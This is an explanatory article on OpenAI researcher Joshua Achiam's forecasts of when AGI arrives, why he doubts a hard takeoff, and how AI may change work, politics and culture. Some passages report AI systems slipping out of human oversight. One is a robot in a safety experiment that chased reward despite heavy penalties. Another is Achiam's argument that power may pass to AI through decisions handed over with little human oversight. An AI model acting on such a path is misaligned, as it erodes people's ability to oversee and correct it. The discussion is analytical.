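# Joshua Achiam's views on when AGI will arrive and how it will change society

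## Who is Joshua Achiam, and what does he mean by AGI?

Joshua Achiam is an artificial intelligence researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2017 to July 2026. He began in safety research, led the mission alignment team from September 2024, and became chief futurist in February 2026. In the last two roles, much of his work was about how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the world. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people now do for pay. Achiam has given his views on it mostly in talks, at company events and in short posts on Twitter, now X.

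### From aerospace to AI safety

Achiam described his career at an online event in February 2026, and OpenAI (2026) published the transcript as *OpenAI's Chief Futurist on AGI and What's Next*. His first ambition was faster-than-light space travel, and he took degrees in physics and aerospace engineering at the University of Florida. Around 2013, while applying to graduate schools, he concluded that artificial intelligence would make such problems much easier to tackle. He went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a PhD and specialised in reinforcement learning, the training of an AI by trial and error with a reward signal. He joined OpenAI as an intern in mid-2017 and stayed on as a safety researcher. He also wrote teaching material, including Spinning Up in Deep RL, an introduction to reinforcement learning with neural networks.

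*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) is a good example of the research. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves an agent free to try anything that raises its score. The paper describes a robot arm learning to assemble a product in a factory, where some of the movements it tries could wreck the arm or hurt people beside it. One remedy is to subtract points for dangerous behaviour, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and a small change in it can ruin the result. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated four-legged robot was rewarded for running in a wide circle and penalised for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, it pursued reward despite massive penalties, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

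Achiam and colleagues kept reward and cost apart instead. Write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that an agent can expect if it follows a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), with later rewards counting for somewhat less, and $J_C(\pi)$ for the total cost, reckoned in the same way. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is a limit that the designer fixes in advance. The algorithm changes the policy in small steps. Each step takes the largest estimated gain in reward that keeps the estimated cost under $d$, and if a bad step has pushed the cost so far over the limit that no such step exists, the next one does nothing but bring it down. The paper has a proof that a single step of the idealised method can overshoot the limit by at most

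$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted size of the step, $\gamma$ is the discount on later costs, and $\epsilon$ measures how much extra cost the new policy could add in a single move. This is a loose guarantee. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies the possible overshoot by 10,000. The experiments are more persuasive. Simulated agents ran in circles, or gathered green apples while avoiding red bombs, and stayed close to their limits through most of training, while a rival method often strayed over or under on the way and usually met the limit only at the end.

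The mathematics does not determine the limit $d$. An engineer can set it for a robot arm, but it is much less obvious who should set it for a system that hundreds of millions of people use, or what should count as a cost. Achiam's later work is largely about such questions.

### The 2018 exchange with Musk

Achiam was also arguing about the speed of AI development early on, according to his testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI, brought the lawsuit and accused its leaders of turning a charity into a source of private wealth. In May 2026 Achiam testified that Musk had explained to 50 or 60 employees at a staff meeting in February 2018 why he was leaving the board. Musk said that Tesla would be competing for the same engineers. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and wanted to work on AI independently and move faster.

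Several safety researchers asked what would happen if Musk started a race to AGI. Achiam joined in and called such a race an "unsafe proposition", as the news site Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. He argued that people knew so little about AGI that it would be reckless to build it before making sure it was safe. Musk "snapped and called me a jackass," Achiam told the jury, according to The American Bazaar's *Musk OpenAI lawsuit federal jury hears of corporate fracture* (2026). At the next staff meeting, his colleagues gave him a small trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

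According to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge, Musk testified that he hadn't called anyone a jackass but might have said something like "don't be a jackass". The trophy, which OpenAI's lawyers brought to court but did not put before the jury, makes it hard to doubt that the two men clashed and that colleagues sided with Achiam. The only evidence of how rude Musk was is the two men's conflicting accounts, given eight years later when both had a stake in the verdict.

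### What counts as safe

By his own account, Achiam started on the technical side of safety and gradually decided that some questions about what is safe have no technical answer, because they depend on negotiating with society about which risks are acceptable. He uses the word "sociotechnical" for this. On this view, the whole social system in which people use the technology has to be safe, and the machine is only one part of it. To get there, people first tell one another what they feel good and bad about, then gradually turn their answers into specifications that everyone agrees on, and engineers build those specifications into the technology.

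Some of this thinking appears in his older posts, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (Achiam checked a draft for major errors). In March 2021 Achiam wrote that AI developers would "get there" if they adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, which meant finding and ranking hazards and making the analysis clear to others. In December 2022 he complained that almost nobody in AGI alignment, the field that tries to make such systems act as people intend, wanted to write a specification. In July 2023 he asked alignment researchers what they meant to protect when they spoke of human values: the biological human form, present political beliefs, or the freedom to change both. If they meant the freedom, he asked which kinds of influence over people's opinions would be legitimate.

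Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this. He thinks ordinary engineering practice is necessary but not sufficient, because the threats from AI are too different from those in other industries. He would also postpone the question of whose values an AI should reflect, because developers can find out whether they are able to make an AI reflect chosen values before they decide which values to choose.

Achiam's own early research offers some support to both men. Constrained policy optimization works with whatever cost function the designer supplies, and nobody had to agree about factory safety before proving the theorem, which favours Mowshowitz. But somebody still has to supply the cost function. This was easy in the experiments. In the circle tests, for example, a robot incurred a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state. Nobody has an equivalent for the whole of human values, and without one the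 method has nothing to enforce. The weak point in Achiam's account is that specifications everyone agrees on are a lot to hope for, and in the February 2026 talk he did not explain what developers should do when people go on disagreeing.

### Mission alignment and the futurist's office

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put Achiam in charge of the new mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, the day the company's technology chief, Mira Murati, announced she was leaving. The team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's name makes its work easy to confuse with alignment research, and Mowshowitz had to publish a correction after first taking Achiam for OpenAI's head of alignment. As the team's leader, Achiam thought about international security, how philanthropies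 might use AI, and kinds of risk that existing safety frameworks could miss.

OpenAI dissolved the team early in 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the company called this a routine reorganisation and said the members would continue similar work. The article also noted that OpenAI had disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on the long-term dangers of AI, in 2024. Lü (2026) gave a harsher account in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writing that Achiam had moved to a nominal post and no longer had the power to review products before release. Lü gave no source for that.

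Achiam described his new job in an OpenAI newsletter, *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. He would study how the world changes in response to AI and AGI, look for what could go wrong early enough for people to act, and point out what could go right. He worked with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had spent his career in the US national laboratories and in government. Their two main themes were the unexpected ways AI might interact with world events or with progress in other sciences, and test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a question. More test-time compute lets a model think for longer and usually answer better. Achiam hoped to publish an essay roughly every two weeks.

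He held the job for less than six months. On 8 July 2026 he announced that he would leave on 24 July, for no particular reason (Qin, 2026, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*, in the Chinese outlet The Paper). *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) listed his departure among a series from the company's safety and alignment teams.

Achiam's position at OpenAI affects how much weight his statements deserve. Under cross-examination in May 2026, he agreed that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million, and Lopatto and Field reported that he had also sold shares for more than $10 million. Qin reported that by July investors valued the company at $852 billion and it was preparing to go public, perhaps at $1 trillion. The belief that AGI is close and will do enormous good helps support that valuation. The main accounts of his thinking as futurist also come from OpenAI itself,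 through its newsletter and an event where a colleague from its Global Affairs staff interviewed him. None of this makes him wrong or insincere, and he was already at OpenAI in 2022 when he dismissed other people's short timelines. But his statements as chief futurist were part of his job, so they need independent support.

### What AGI means

OpenAI defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When a questioner at the February 2026 event asked Achiam what he meant by the term, he referred to the charter but described AGI in his own words as a system capable of "most of the economically valuable work that people do today".

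The paraphrase sets a slightly lower bar, because a system that only matches people would meet it. Achiam also left out "highly autonomous", although he mentioned autonomy a moment later when he listed what critics find missing in present systems. His list also included the ability to learn from a few examples of experience, and the many tasks at which people are still better. The word "today" limits valuable work to the work people do at present. Without that limit, the standard could keep changing, as it would have when industrial machinery took over most farming and people moved into other jobs. A machine could then do most of the jobs of 2026 and still fall short of AGI in 2040.

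OpenAI has not always used the charter's wording. On a web page titled *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which compares intelligence and doesn't mention jobs.

These differences can move a forecast by years. For example, a system might do most paid desk work but be unable to lay bricks, change dressings or pick fruit. If, to use invented figures, desk work earns 60 per cent of all wages in an economy but takes up 45 per cent of the hours, a system that can do nine-tenths of it can do 54 per cent of all work measured by wages, but only about 40 per cent measured by hours. Two forecasters who define AGI as a system that can do most work could therefore agree on every fact about this one and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because one counts wages and the other counts hours. Someone who thinks of AGI as being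 smarter than humans might not consider manual work relevant at all.

Neither the charter nor Achiam specifies which count to use. The choice matters for the benefits he expects as well as for the date. In the same talk, he looked forward to a world in which automation provides all the goods and services people depend on at little or no cost. AI that can do only desk work cannot provide all of this by itself, because someone or something still has to grow food and build houses. If AGI arrives first as software, the abundance he describes could come much later.

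Three other terms often come up in arguments about his views. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field, a much higher bar than AGI under any of these definitions. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks. People often confuse the last two, but someone can expect AGI within two years and superintelligence twenty years after that. When Achiam wrote in April 2023 that a hard takeoff was "extremely unlikely", he was talking about the speed of that jump, not about when AGI would arrive.

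## When does Achiam expect AGI, and how has his answer changed?

In November 2022 Achiam expected AGI within two decades. In February 2026 he told an online audience that within a couple of years people would look back and say it had already arrived. He gave no probability for any year on either occasion, so the evidence for the change is loosely worded posts and one answer at a company event.

### The 2022 forecast

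Achiam's fullest early statement is a Twitter thread of 28 numbered posts from 12 November 2022, eighteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other safety researchers responded quickly. Krueger (2022) wrote the next day that many of the thread's points deserved more attention, but also had several significant disagreements with it.

Achiam called his timelines "short-ish", meaning AGI within two decades, and he expected things to get weird soon. He said a prediction made two years earlier, around the end of 2020, still felt approximately right. He wrote that the field was about a decade into "the cement pouring" and had another decade to go.

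A decade before 2022 was 2012, about when neural networks with many layers began to beat other methods, and a year before Achiam chose AI for his PhD. A decade after 2022 is 2032. But poured cement is a foundation, and Achiam didn't say whether AGI would arrive as soon as the foundation was ready. On the most natural reading he expected AGI in the early 2030s, and on the most cautious one by 2042. Either way, his estimate hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, despite two years of progress.

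He was much less patient with people who expected it sooner. In another post on the same day, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he wrote that "the claimed timelines and probabilities are just way, way out of connection to reality". In the same thread, he argued that such claims spread because a culture of anxious speculation in AI safety punished people socially for pushing back. He added that those who could have argued the other side had neither the time nor the standing to write the long, jargon-filled papers that the community demanded, and that the claims could not be disproved for another decade or so.

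It isn't clear which timelines Achiam meant. In the thread he was criticizing high estimates of the risk of human extinction in under ten years, and someone can reject those estimates and still expect AGI in five. Mowshowitz took him to be dismissing short AGI timelines as well. He replied that many current and former OpenAI people, including Altman, held the kind of timelines Achiam had called unreal, and wondered what Achiam made of that. The objection has some force even if Achiam meant only extinction timelines, because he forecast another decade of groundwork and treated it as a safe period in which little could prove the pessimists right or wrong.

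By January 2025 he was writing that the changes AI would bring were likely to begin this decade. He gave no date for AGI itself, so although the statement sounds more urgent, it is consistent with still expecting AGI in 2032.

### "Within a couple of years"

Achiam gave the first clear sign of a shorter timeline in February 2026, in the newsletter that introduced him as OpenAI's chief futurist. He wrote that the agricultural revolution had taken millennia, the industrial revolution centuries and the internet revolution decades, and that an intelligence revolution was about to transform the world "over just a few years". In the same issue, Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, wrote that reasonable experts disagreed, sometimes dramatically, about timelines, thresholds and bottlenecks.

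Later that month, a questioner at the OpenAI event asked him how AGI would differ from current AI. He answered that it might not differ that much, and that by most subjective measures, AI systems at the time were already close to what people would once have called AGI. He then went through three shortcomings that people in the field usually cite when they say AGI has not arrived.

One is that AI does not yet outperform people at everything, because it is still worse at a long tail of tasks. Achiam expected research to close this gap gradually and gave no rate. The objection is odd given his own definition, which covers only most of the economically valuable work that people do today. A system can be bad at thousands of tasks and still meet that definition, as long as those tasks don't add up to a large share of paid work. Achiam himself shifted from "everything" to "most tasks" during the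 answer, and the gap is much smaller under the second wording.

He had firmer evidence on the length of tasks AI can do by itself. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, plots each model's time horizon against its release date. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes in about half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Achiam estimated that the best models had time horizons of roughly five to ten hours, and that this figure was doubling about every seven months. He mentioned a debate about whether the measure was still good, but saw an almost predictable curve leading to very long tasks.

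The curve is real evidence, but it covers less than his argument needs. METR's tasks are largely software, which is a small part of the economy. Achiam also introduced the measure as the length of task that AI can do "reliably", while the threshold is a coin flip. The difference is large. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. If its time horizon is $h$, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then

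$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

A model with a ten-hour horizon finishes a ten-hour task half the time. If mistakes were spread evenly over time, it would finish tasks of about an hour and a half nine times in ten, and tasks of about nine minutes 99 times in a hundred. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, and a model can sometimes catch its own. Still, an employer who needs work done properly without checking it will wait longer for AGI than one who can throw away half the results.

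The last shortcoming on Achiam's list was continual learning, the ability to learn from a few examples of experience, as a new employee does. He thought the field was on track here too. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already learn a little from examples in its context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and he expected to see more of this as models took on longer tasks. This is the least supported part of his answer, because he offered no measurement or trend for continual learning. A model also loses what it learned in its context window when the window is cleared, unless someone saves it as notes or trains the model on it, whereas an employee remembers what she learned the day before. Achiam told the questioner to ask OpenAI's research team, whom he called the real authorities.

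He concluded that in about two years, by early 2028, people would recognise that AI had already passed the threshold, though they might struggle to name the moment. This implies that AGI will arrive by then, perhaps well before. In November 2022, a little over three years before he made this forecast, he had thought AGI was another decade away.

Some of that shift may come from a change in definition, since Achiam didn't define AGI in the 2022 thread and could have had a more demanding standard in mind. Most of it probably comes from what models had learned to do. He told the audience that AI conversations in papers from 2015 were cute, cherry-picked and close to gibberish, and that by 2025 AI was cracking very hard open research problems. A forecast of 2028 falls well inside the ten years he treated as too short in 2022. If his dismissal that November covered AGI timelines, he now holds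 a view he dismissed then.

### Has it already happened?

Achiam returned to the question in an interview with Theo Jaffee for a podcast by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm posted it on 4 August 2026 under the title "Did We Already Reach AGI?" According to the summary on the page for *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), he believes society may have already entered an AGI era without fully recognising it.

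That would bring his forecast forward again, from early 2028 to the present or the past. But the show's makers chose the wording, and they had every reason to want a striking answer to its title. *Lessons from Joshua Achiam*, a web page that paraphrases the interview point by point, credits him with the milder claim that people quickly get used to abilities that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. The page cites the February event for the idea that people may recognise the threshold only in hindsight. The safest conclusion is that by August he took the question seriously and held a view close to the one he gave in February.

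People outside the field could miss the arrival of AGI by a year, according to a speaker at an April 2026 panel with Achiam, Altman and the OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet. The speaker was probably Achiam, judging by the order of the conversation in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). AI progress happens over weeks and months, the speaker said, but people outside the field try a product perhaps every half year. They often leave it on the default setting, where the model doesn't think for long, and conclude that AI still makes the mistakes they remember. These habits also make "people will look back and say so" a poor test, because it depends on how closely people have been paying attention as well as on what the machines can do.

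### What the doubling times imply

Achiam's 2022 thread also contains a forecast about the rate of progress. He expected models to become about an order of magnitude better at general tasks every two years, though he was unsure where the gains would run out on specific ones. A tenfold gain in 24 months implies a doubling time of

$$24 \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 7.2 \text{ months}.$$

This is almost exactly the seven months he quoted from METR in 2026, by which time he had cut his expected wait for AGI to two years. He seems to have estimated the speed well but not the date. Perhaps he underestimated how capable the models of 2022 already were, or overestimated how much more they had to improve.

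METR's curve fits Achiam's forecast only if "better at general tasks" means "able to do longer tasks", which he did not say in 2022. This makes the match less impressive, because "better" could be measured in other ways. A model that scores 50 per cent on a test cannot score ten times higher, but it could make a tenth as many mistakes, do the same work for a tenth of the price, or handle tasks ten times as long, and it could do any one of these without the others.

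Progress has also been faster than both numbers. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow about a hundredfold in two years, compared with about elevenfold if they double every seven months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

The figures Achiam quoted in February did not match each other. According to METR, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about three hours by February. Reaching the five to ten hours he quoted required it to double every three to five months. The trend was therefore faster than he described, and his "couple of years" was cautious given the evidence he cited for it.

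Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, models would reach a time horizon of one full-time working year (about 2,000 hours) in mid-2030 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and in autumn 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Neither date is a forecast of AGI, because most jobs do not consist of a single year-long task. Plenty of valuable work comes in pieces of an hour or less, which models could handle much earlier if they were reliable enough and had learned the particulars of the job. For that work, the other two items on Achiam's list are now bigger obstacles than the time horizon.

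### Why he rejects a hard takeoff

Achiam came to expect AGI sooner, but he kept his view of what would happen next. The usual argument for a hard takeoff is that a system of roughly human ability could improve its own design, and the improved system could do the same faster. In the 2022 thread, Achiam objected that there are bottlenecks to superintelligent performance in many domains. By this he meant "absolutely not in the first week of a bootstrapping event", rather than "never" or even "takes decades".

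The argument works well at that scale. Suppose that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at the ordinary pace of research. To do it in a week, an AI would have to speed up nearly everything and fit the steps it couldn't speed up into those seven days. Training one large model can take months, experiments in biology have to wait for cells to grow, and new chips have to wait for factories. If even a fifth of the work cannot go faster, the whole process would still take at least two years.

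The best reply is that an AI might find a way to avoid the slow steps, for instance by getting far more out of the computers and models it already has. That would shorten the wait, perhaps by a lot. Achiam rules out only a takeoff within the first week and allows for one that takes less than decades, so his position is compatible with a year-long takeoff, which many people would call an explosion.

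In April 2023 he added another reason, writing that a hard takeoff was "largely ruled out on physical grounds". In the same post he teased Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, for calling it utterly impossible. He did not explain the physics there, but *Lessons from Joshua Achiam* paraphrases a fuller version of the idea from the 2026 interview. Achiam conjectured that there may be a limit on how intelligent a model can become, because a given amount of energy and space can support only so much computation. He could not say how far present systems were from that limit, and wanted a mathematical model before he would forecast anything with confidence.

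A physical limit on AI capability is weak evidence against rapid progress if we don't know how high the limit is. The best-known physical limit, Landauer's bound on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, is far below what today's chips use, which leaves a great deal of room for improvement. If Achiam still holds that physics largely rules out a hard takeoff, his argument has to rest mostly on the bottlenecks, since they limit how fast AI improves rather than how capable it can eventually become.

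By 2026 OpenAI had made AI that improves itself part of its plans. At the April panel, one speaker said the company's official goal was to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Another, apparently Ecoffet, expected this to be disruptive in two ways. A system able to do AI research could also do other advanced mental work, and it might speed up AI progress, so the following year would probably bring more change than the years before. The transcript contains no clear statement from Achiam on this. He did discuss recursive self-improvement with Jaffee, and according to the podcast's summary, he explained why the biggest changes may arrive gradually, which fits what he wrote in 2022.

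METR's figures bear on this as well. A fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 is what one would expect to see if AI had begun to speed up its own development, though more money and more chips could produce the same thing. Imagine that the trend continues and each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before. The sum of all the doublings is then finite:

$$\frac{3.6}{1-0.9} = 36 \text{ months},$$

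so on paper the time horizon becomes infinite three years after it starts. Bottlenecks would break the pattern long before that. But even without them, the first twenty doublings would take more than two and a half years, and by then the time horizon would stand at about 14,000 years of one person's work. Only at that stage would a doubling take less than two weeks. On a curve like this, AI passes human ability over a period of years, and the explosive part comes afterwards. Achiam could be right that there will be no sudden jump from human level and still be too relaxed about the total time available.

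Other informed people expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His disagreement with Achiam is smaller than the twelve years between 2028 and 2040 suggest, because full automation is a much stricter threshold. It includes the many uncommon tasks that Achiam's definition lets a system fail. The last few jobs could easily take longer to automate than all the rest. Both men would be right if AI could do most of today's paid work by 2028 and people were still doing the remainder in 2039.

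## What does Achiam expect AI to change in work, politics and culture?

Achiam expects AI to affect every part of human life, in an order he set out in a Twitter thread in January 2025. Change would show first in the prices of goods and labour, and would then force businesses, institutions and countries to adopt new strategies. After that it would force a change in philosophy, because people would have to ask what their role is if machines can do everything they care about. *The Challenge of the Intelligence Age*, on his website, reprints the thread beside the recording of a talk loosely based on it.

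The thread is mostly about equilibria, arrangements that last because nobody gains by abandoning them alone. Achiam thought AI would upend the assumptions behind many that look robust. His examples were domestic and international politics, the efficiency of markets, the pace of technological progress, social graphs (who is connected to whom) and "the emotional dependency of people on other people". He didn't explain how any of them would break, but the last is easy to imagine. People put up with a good deal from friends and relatives, partly because they can't easily get company and advice elsewhere. If a machine offers both at any hour, some friendships that looked solid may weaken.

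Achiam gave the talk in early October 2025 at The Curve, a conference run by the Golden Gate Institute. In a thread summarizing it, he wrote that the "Intelligence Age" would test every system people rely on, from markets and institutions to their understanding of purpose and meaning. He also thought it would raise questions that need new scholarship, but that some old stories, such as those about curiosity and love, would survive.

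### Four areas and a comparison of speeds

By February 2026, Achiam grouped AI's effects into four areas: social life, the economy, science and technology, and security. In OpenAI's transcript of an event that month, he included people's inner thoughts in social life because people now talk through their ideas with AIs that expand on them. In science, he said AI had contributed to work on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had helped design laboratory experiments.

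He described the four areas as linked. A scientific discovery cuts the cost of making something, and firms that use the old method have to adapt or close. When times get hard, people organise their communities differently and make different art. This is close to the sequence in the thread, but it starts with science. Some links are much harder to foresee. In the OpenAI newsletter that introduced him as futurist, he noted that the web brought online shopping but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns, and helped private firms get satellite intelligence that only armed forces used to have.

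Achiam compares AI's speed with that of the farming, industrial and internet revolutions mainly to argue that people will have far less time to adjust to AI. People who settled in towns had to invent laws and customs for living close together. Industrial cities fouled their air and water, and made some residents sicker, until society agreed on new standards. Achiam hopes for similar standards for AI.

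The comparison doesn't measure quite the same thing in both cases. Farming took millennia to spread and remake societies, while Achiam's main evidence for AI's speed is how much models improved between 2015 and 2025. He conceded at the same event that changes in society were lagging well behind the technology. His other evidence, that hundreds of millions of people took up ChatGPT within a few years, is more relevant because it concerns adoption. But people can use a product every day for years before it changes how an economy works.

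### Have prices moved first?

Prices have mostly risen so far, as companies rush to buy the things AI runs on. Achiam didn't say in the thread which way prices would move, but automation ought to make goods cheaper, and he has since spoken of meeting everyone's basic needs at a much lower cost. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put the capital investment of six major AI firms in 2025 at roughly $300 billion and reported that their demand was raising costs that manufacturers then passed on to buyers of consumer electronics. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found higher prices for memory chips and software, and judged the increases large enough to lift headline inflation.

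The price of labour has changed much less. Carollo and colleagues found small, mixed effects on the labour market, with some signs of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Furman (2026) similarly called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November.

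Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the data centre boom had raised American GDP. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, but he put the increase at only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the extra equipment comes from abroad and imports don't add to GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, he put it at about 0.6 per cent.

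AI's effect is clearest in those share prices. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so it can triple before AI has made any worker more productive.

Achiam was right that AI would affect markets early, but the order in his thread was wrong. Technology firms changed their strategies first, by deciding to spend hundreds of billions on data centres, and that spending pushed prices up. The thread seems to imply that cheap automation would lower prices and everyone else would then have to respond, but that has barely started.

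It could still come. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a report for Yicai, Feng (2026) quotes Furman as saying that most firms have not yet used AI on any scale. Furman says some have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use it, while perhaps a tenth have learned how and gained a lot. He expected annual growth in labour productivity to rise from 1.5 per cent to about 2.5 per cent, not the 10 per cent that some in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour takes 28 years to double at 2.5 per cent growth and about seven at 10 per cent. A transformation "over just a few years" needs growth closer to 10 per cent.

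### Work and the IBM example

At the February event, Achiam gave his most specific example of how AI might change work. He said IBM's share price had fallen by around 10 per cent amid talk that an AI product could write COBOL, an old programming language that many financial systems still run on. Maintaining COBOL is tedious and important, and IBM has many of the people who can do it. Investors apparently reasoned that IBM would lose business if anyone with the tool could do the work. Achiam thought IBM might instead gain in the long run, because customers already trust it with these systems and its experts could use the same tool to do more.

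Whether experts gain depends on how much more work customers order when it gets cheaper. Suppose a tool lets an expert do $k$ times as much in an hour, and the price of the work falls in proportion. If demand has a constant price elasticity $\varepsilon$ (roughly, a price cut of 1 per cent raises the amount ordered by $\varepsilon$ per cent), the total hours of expert work change by a factor of

$$k^{\varepsilon - 1}.$$

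A tool that triples output raises hours by 73 per cent if $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and cuts them by 42 per cent if it is 0.5. Banks have put off replacing old code for decades, so 1.5 is plausible for a while, but each bank only needs to replace its COBOL once.

At the April 2026 panel, whose transcript OpenAI also published, Achiam said AI would make doctors' workloads manageable and would not replace them. Radiology is an encouraging precedent. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that hospitals now want more radiologists, despite earlier predictions that AI would make radiologists useless. With AI, each radiologist can get through many more scans.

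The IBM example is about a company, however, and a company can do well while employing fewer people. IBM could win more COBOL contracts and complete them with half the programmers. Achiam's argument is also in tension with a hope he expressed in April, that people will start businesses in which a team of AIs handles everything the founder has no expertise in. IBM's shareholders were afraid of competition from founders like that. Both forecasts can come true only if some customers pay for a trusted name and others don't care about it. That seems likely enough, because a bank will be choosier about its payment system than a café about its website.

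Achiam acknowledged that workers don't share his enthusiasm. He said that when they hear about AI at work, they wonder whether it will replace them, and he called this worry "an elephant in the room". He also thought they were right to be concerned about workplace surveillance.

### Who makes the decisions

Achiam's main idea about power within a country predates the thread. In April 2023 he criticised AI safety researchers for assuming that an AI would have to seize power by stealth or force. "It won't have to take what it is given freely," he wrote. He argued that companies want systems that can handle increasingly complex decisions with little or no human oversight, and that the market rewards developers who supply them. Among other problems, he wanted researchers to work on how to stop such a system from putting "a political thumb on the scale".

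Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else that Achiam has written, agrees with him here. He argues in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* that once AI does a task better than people, any person, company or nation that refuses to hand it to AI will fall behind. If so, a large transfer of power could happen without a vote or a new law. For example, a benefits office might let a model decide simple claims to save money, then harder ones, and after some years few of the staff would know how to decide a claim themselves.

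At the April panel, Achiam said that people had debated for years how outsiders improperly influence societies, and that AI would make such existing problems more urgent. He worried that new tools would make democracies easier to attack in the near term, but he hoped that governments and new institutions could use AI to systematically find and fix the weaknesses. He was vaguer about when these defenses would come, which suggests that he expects attackers to benefit first.

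### Why he chose "Her"

On 17 August 2023, Achiam wrote that Spike Jonze's 2013 film *Her* was "the only AI movie that correctly predicts the future". In the film, a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the funny, attentive AI that runs his computer and phone. She and the other AIs eventually leave because they have outgrown human company.

Someone replied by citing the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared *Her* to a film in which schoolchildren can buy atom bombs at the corner shop and life otherwise goes on as normal. Achiam answered that *Her* shows a world in which "prosaic alignment", making AI safe with roughly the methods that already exist, works well enough to avoid disaster, but the AIs then want to do their own thing and the results are strange and messy. He replied "1000%" when another commenter, Caleb Moses, suggested that the film does well because it mostly predicts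 humans, whom we know a lot about, and not AI, which we know little about.

The first defence is a claim about how AIs will behave, and the second is close to a retraction of it. Mowshowitz grants that the film may be a good guide to how people would react to such AIs, but says it is a very poor prediction of the AIs themselves, which he considers the part that matters. He thinks that Samantha and the other AIs leave the humans unharmed because the writer thought that felt right, and that nothing in the film's world explains it.

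Mowshowitz is right about the AIs, and the film is also weak on the economy. Its hero writes other people's personal letters for a living, in a world where a machine could obviously write them. By the standard of Achiam's own thread, that job should have been among the first to disappear. The film does show the change he listed as emotional dependency. The hero's feelings are real, his friends get used to them quickly, and Samantha's departure hurts him as much as a person's would. "Her" fits the rest of Achiam's thinking as a prediction about people, but it is no evidence that present methods will keep AI friendly.

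Achiam also expects some things about people to stay the same. Asked in April which human qualities would matter most, he named character, commitment, effort and compassion. Another panellist, apparently Altman, then described visiting a café staffed by a robot. He found the coffee delicious but the visit unfulfilling, and he missed the barista.

### Thinking further ahead than a rival

In relations between states, Achiam is most interested in test-time compute, which lets a model think for longer. In February he explained why by comparing it to chess. A chess program chooses its next move by following possible sequences of moves and replies to see who wins. Achiam said a program that can look ten moves ahead will probably always beat one that can look only five. A country with far more compute than its rival would likewise tend to find better strategies, so each has a reason to match or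 exceed the other's compute.

Extra compute buys less foresight than this suggests, at least for a machine that checks every possibility. If there are $b$ options at each turn, looking $d$ turns ahead means checking $b^d$ lines of play. Multiplying the available compute by $k$ therefore adds only

$$\Delta d = \frac{\log k}{\log b}$$

turns. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so ten times the compute adds about two-thirds of a turn, and going from five turns to ten takes some 50 million times as much. A machine with good judgement ignores most options. If it takes only three seriously at each turn, ten times the compute adds about two turns. Real conflicts are also unlike chess in that neither side can see all of the other's pieces.

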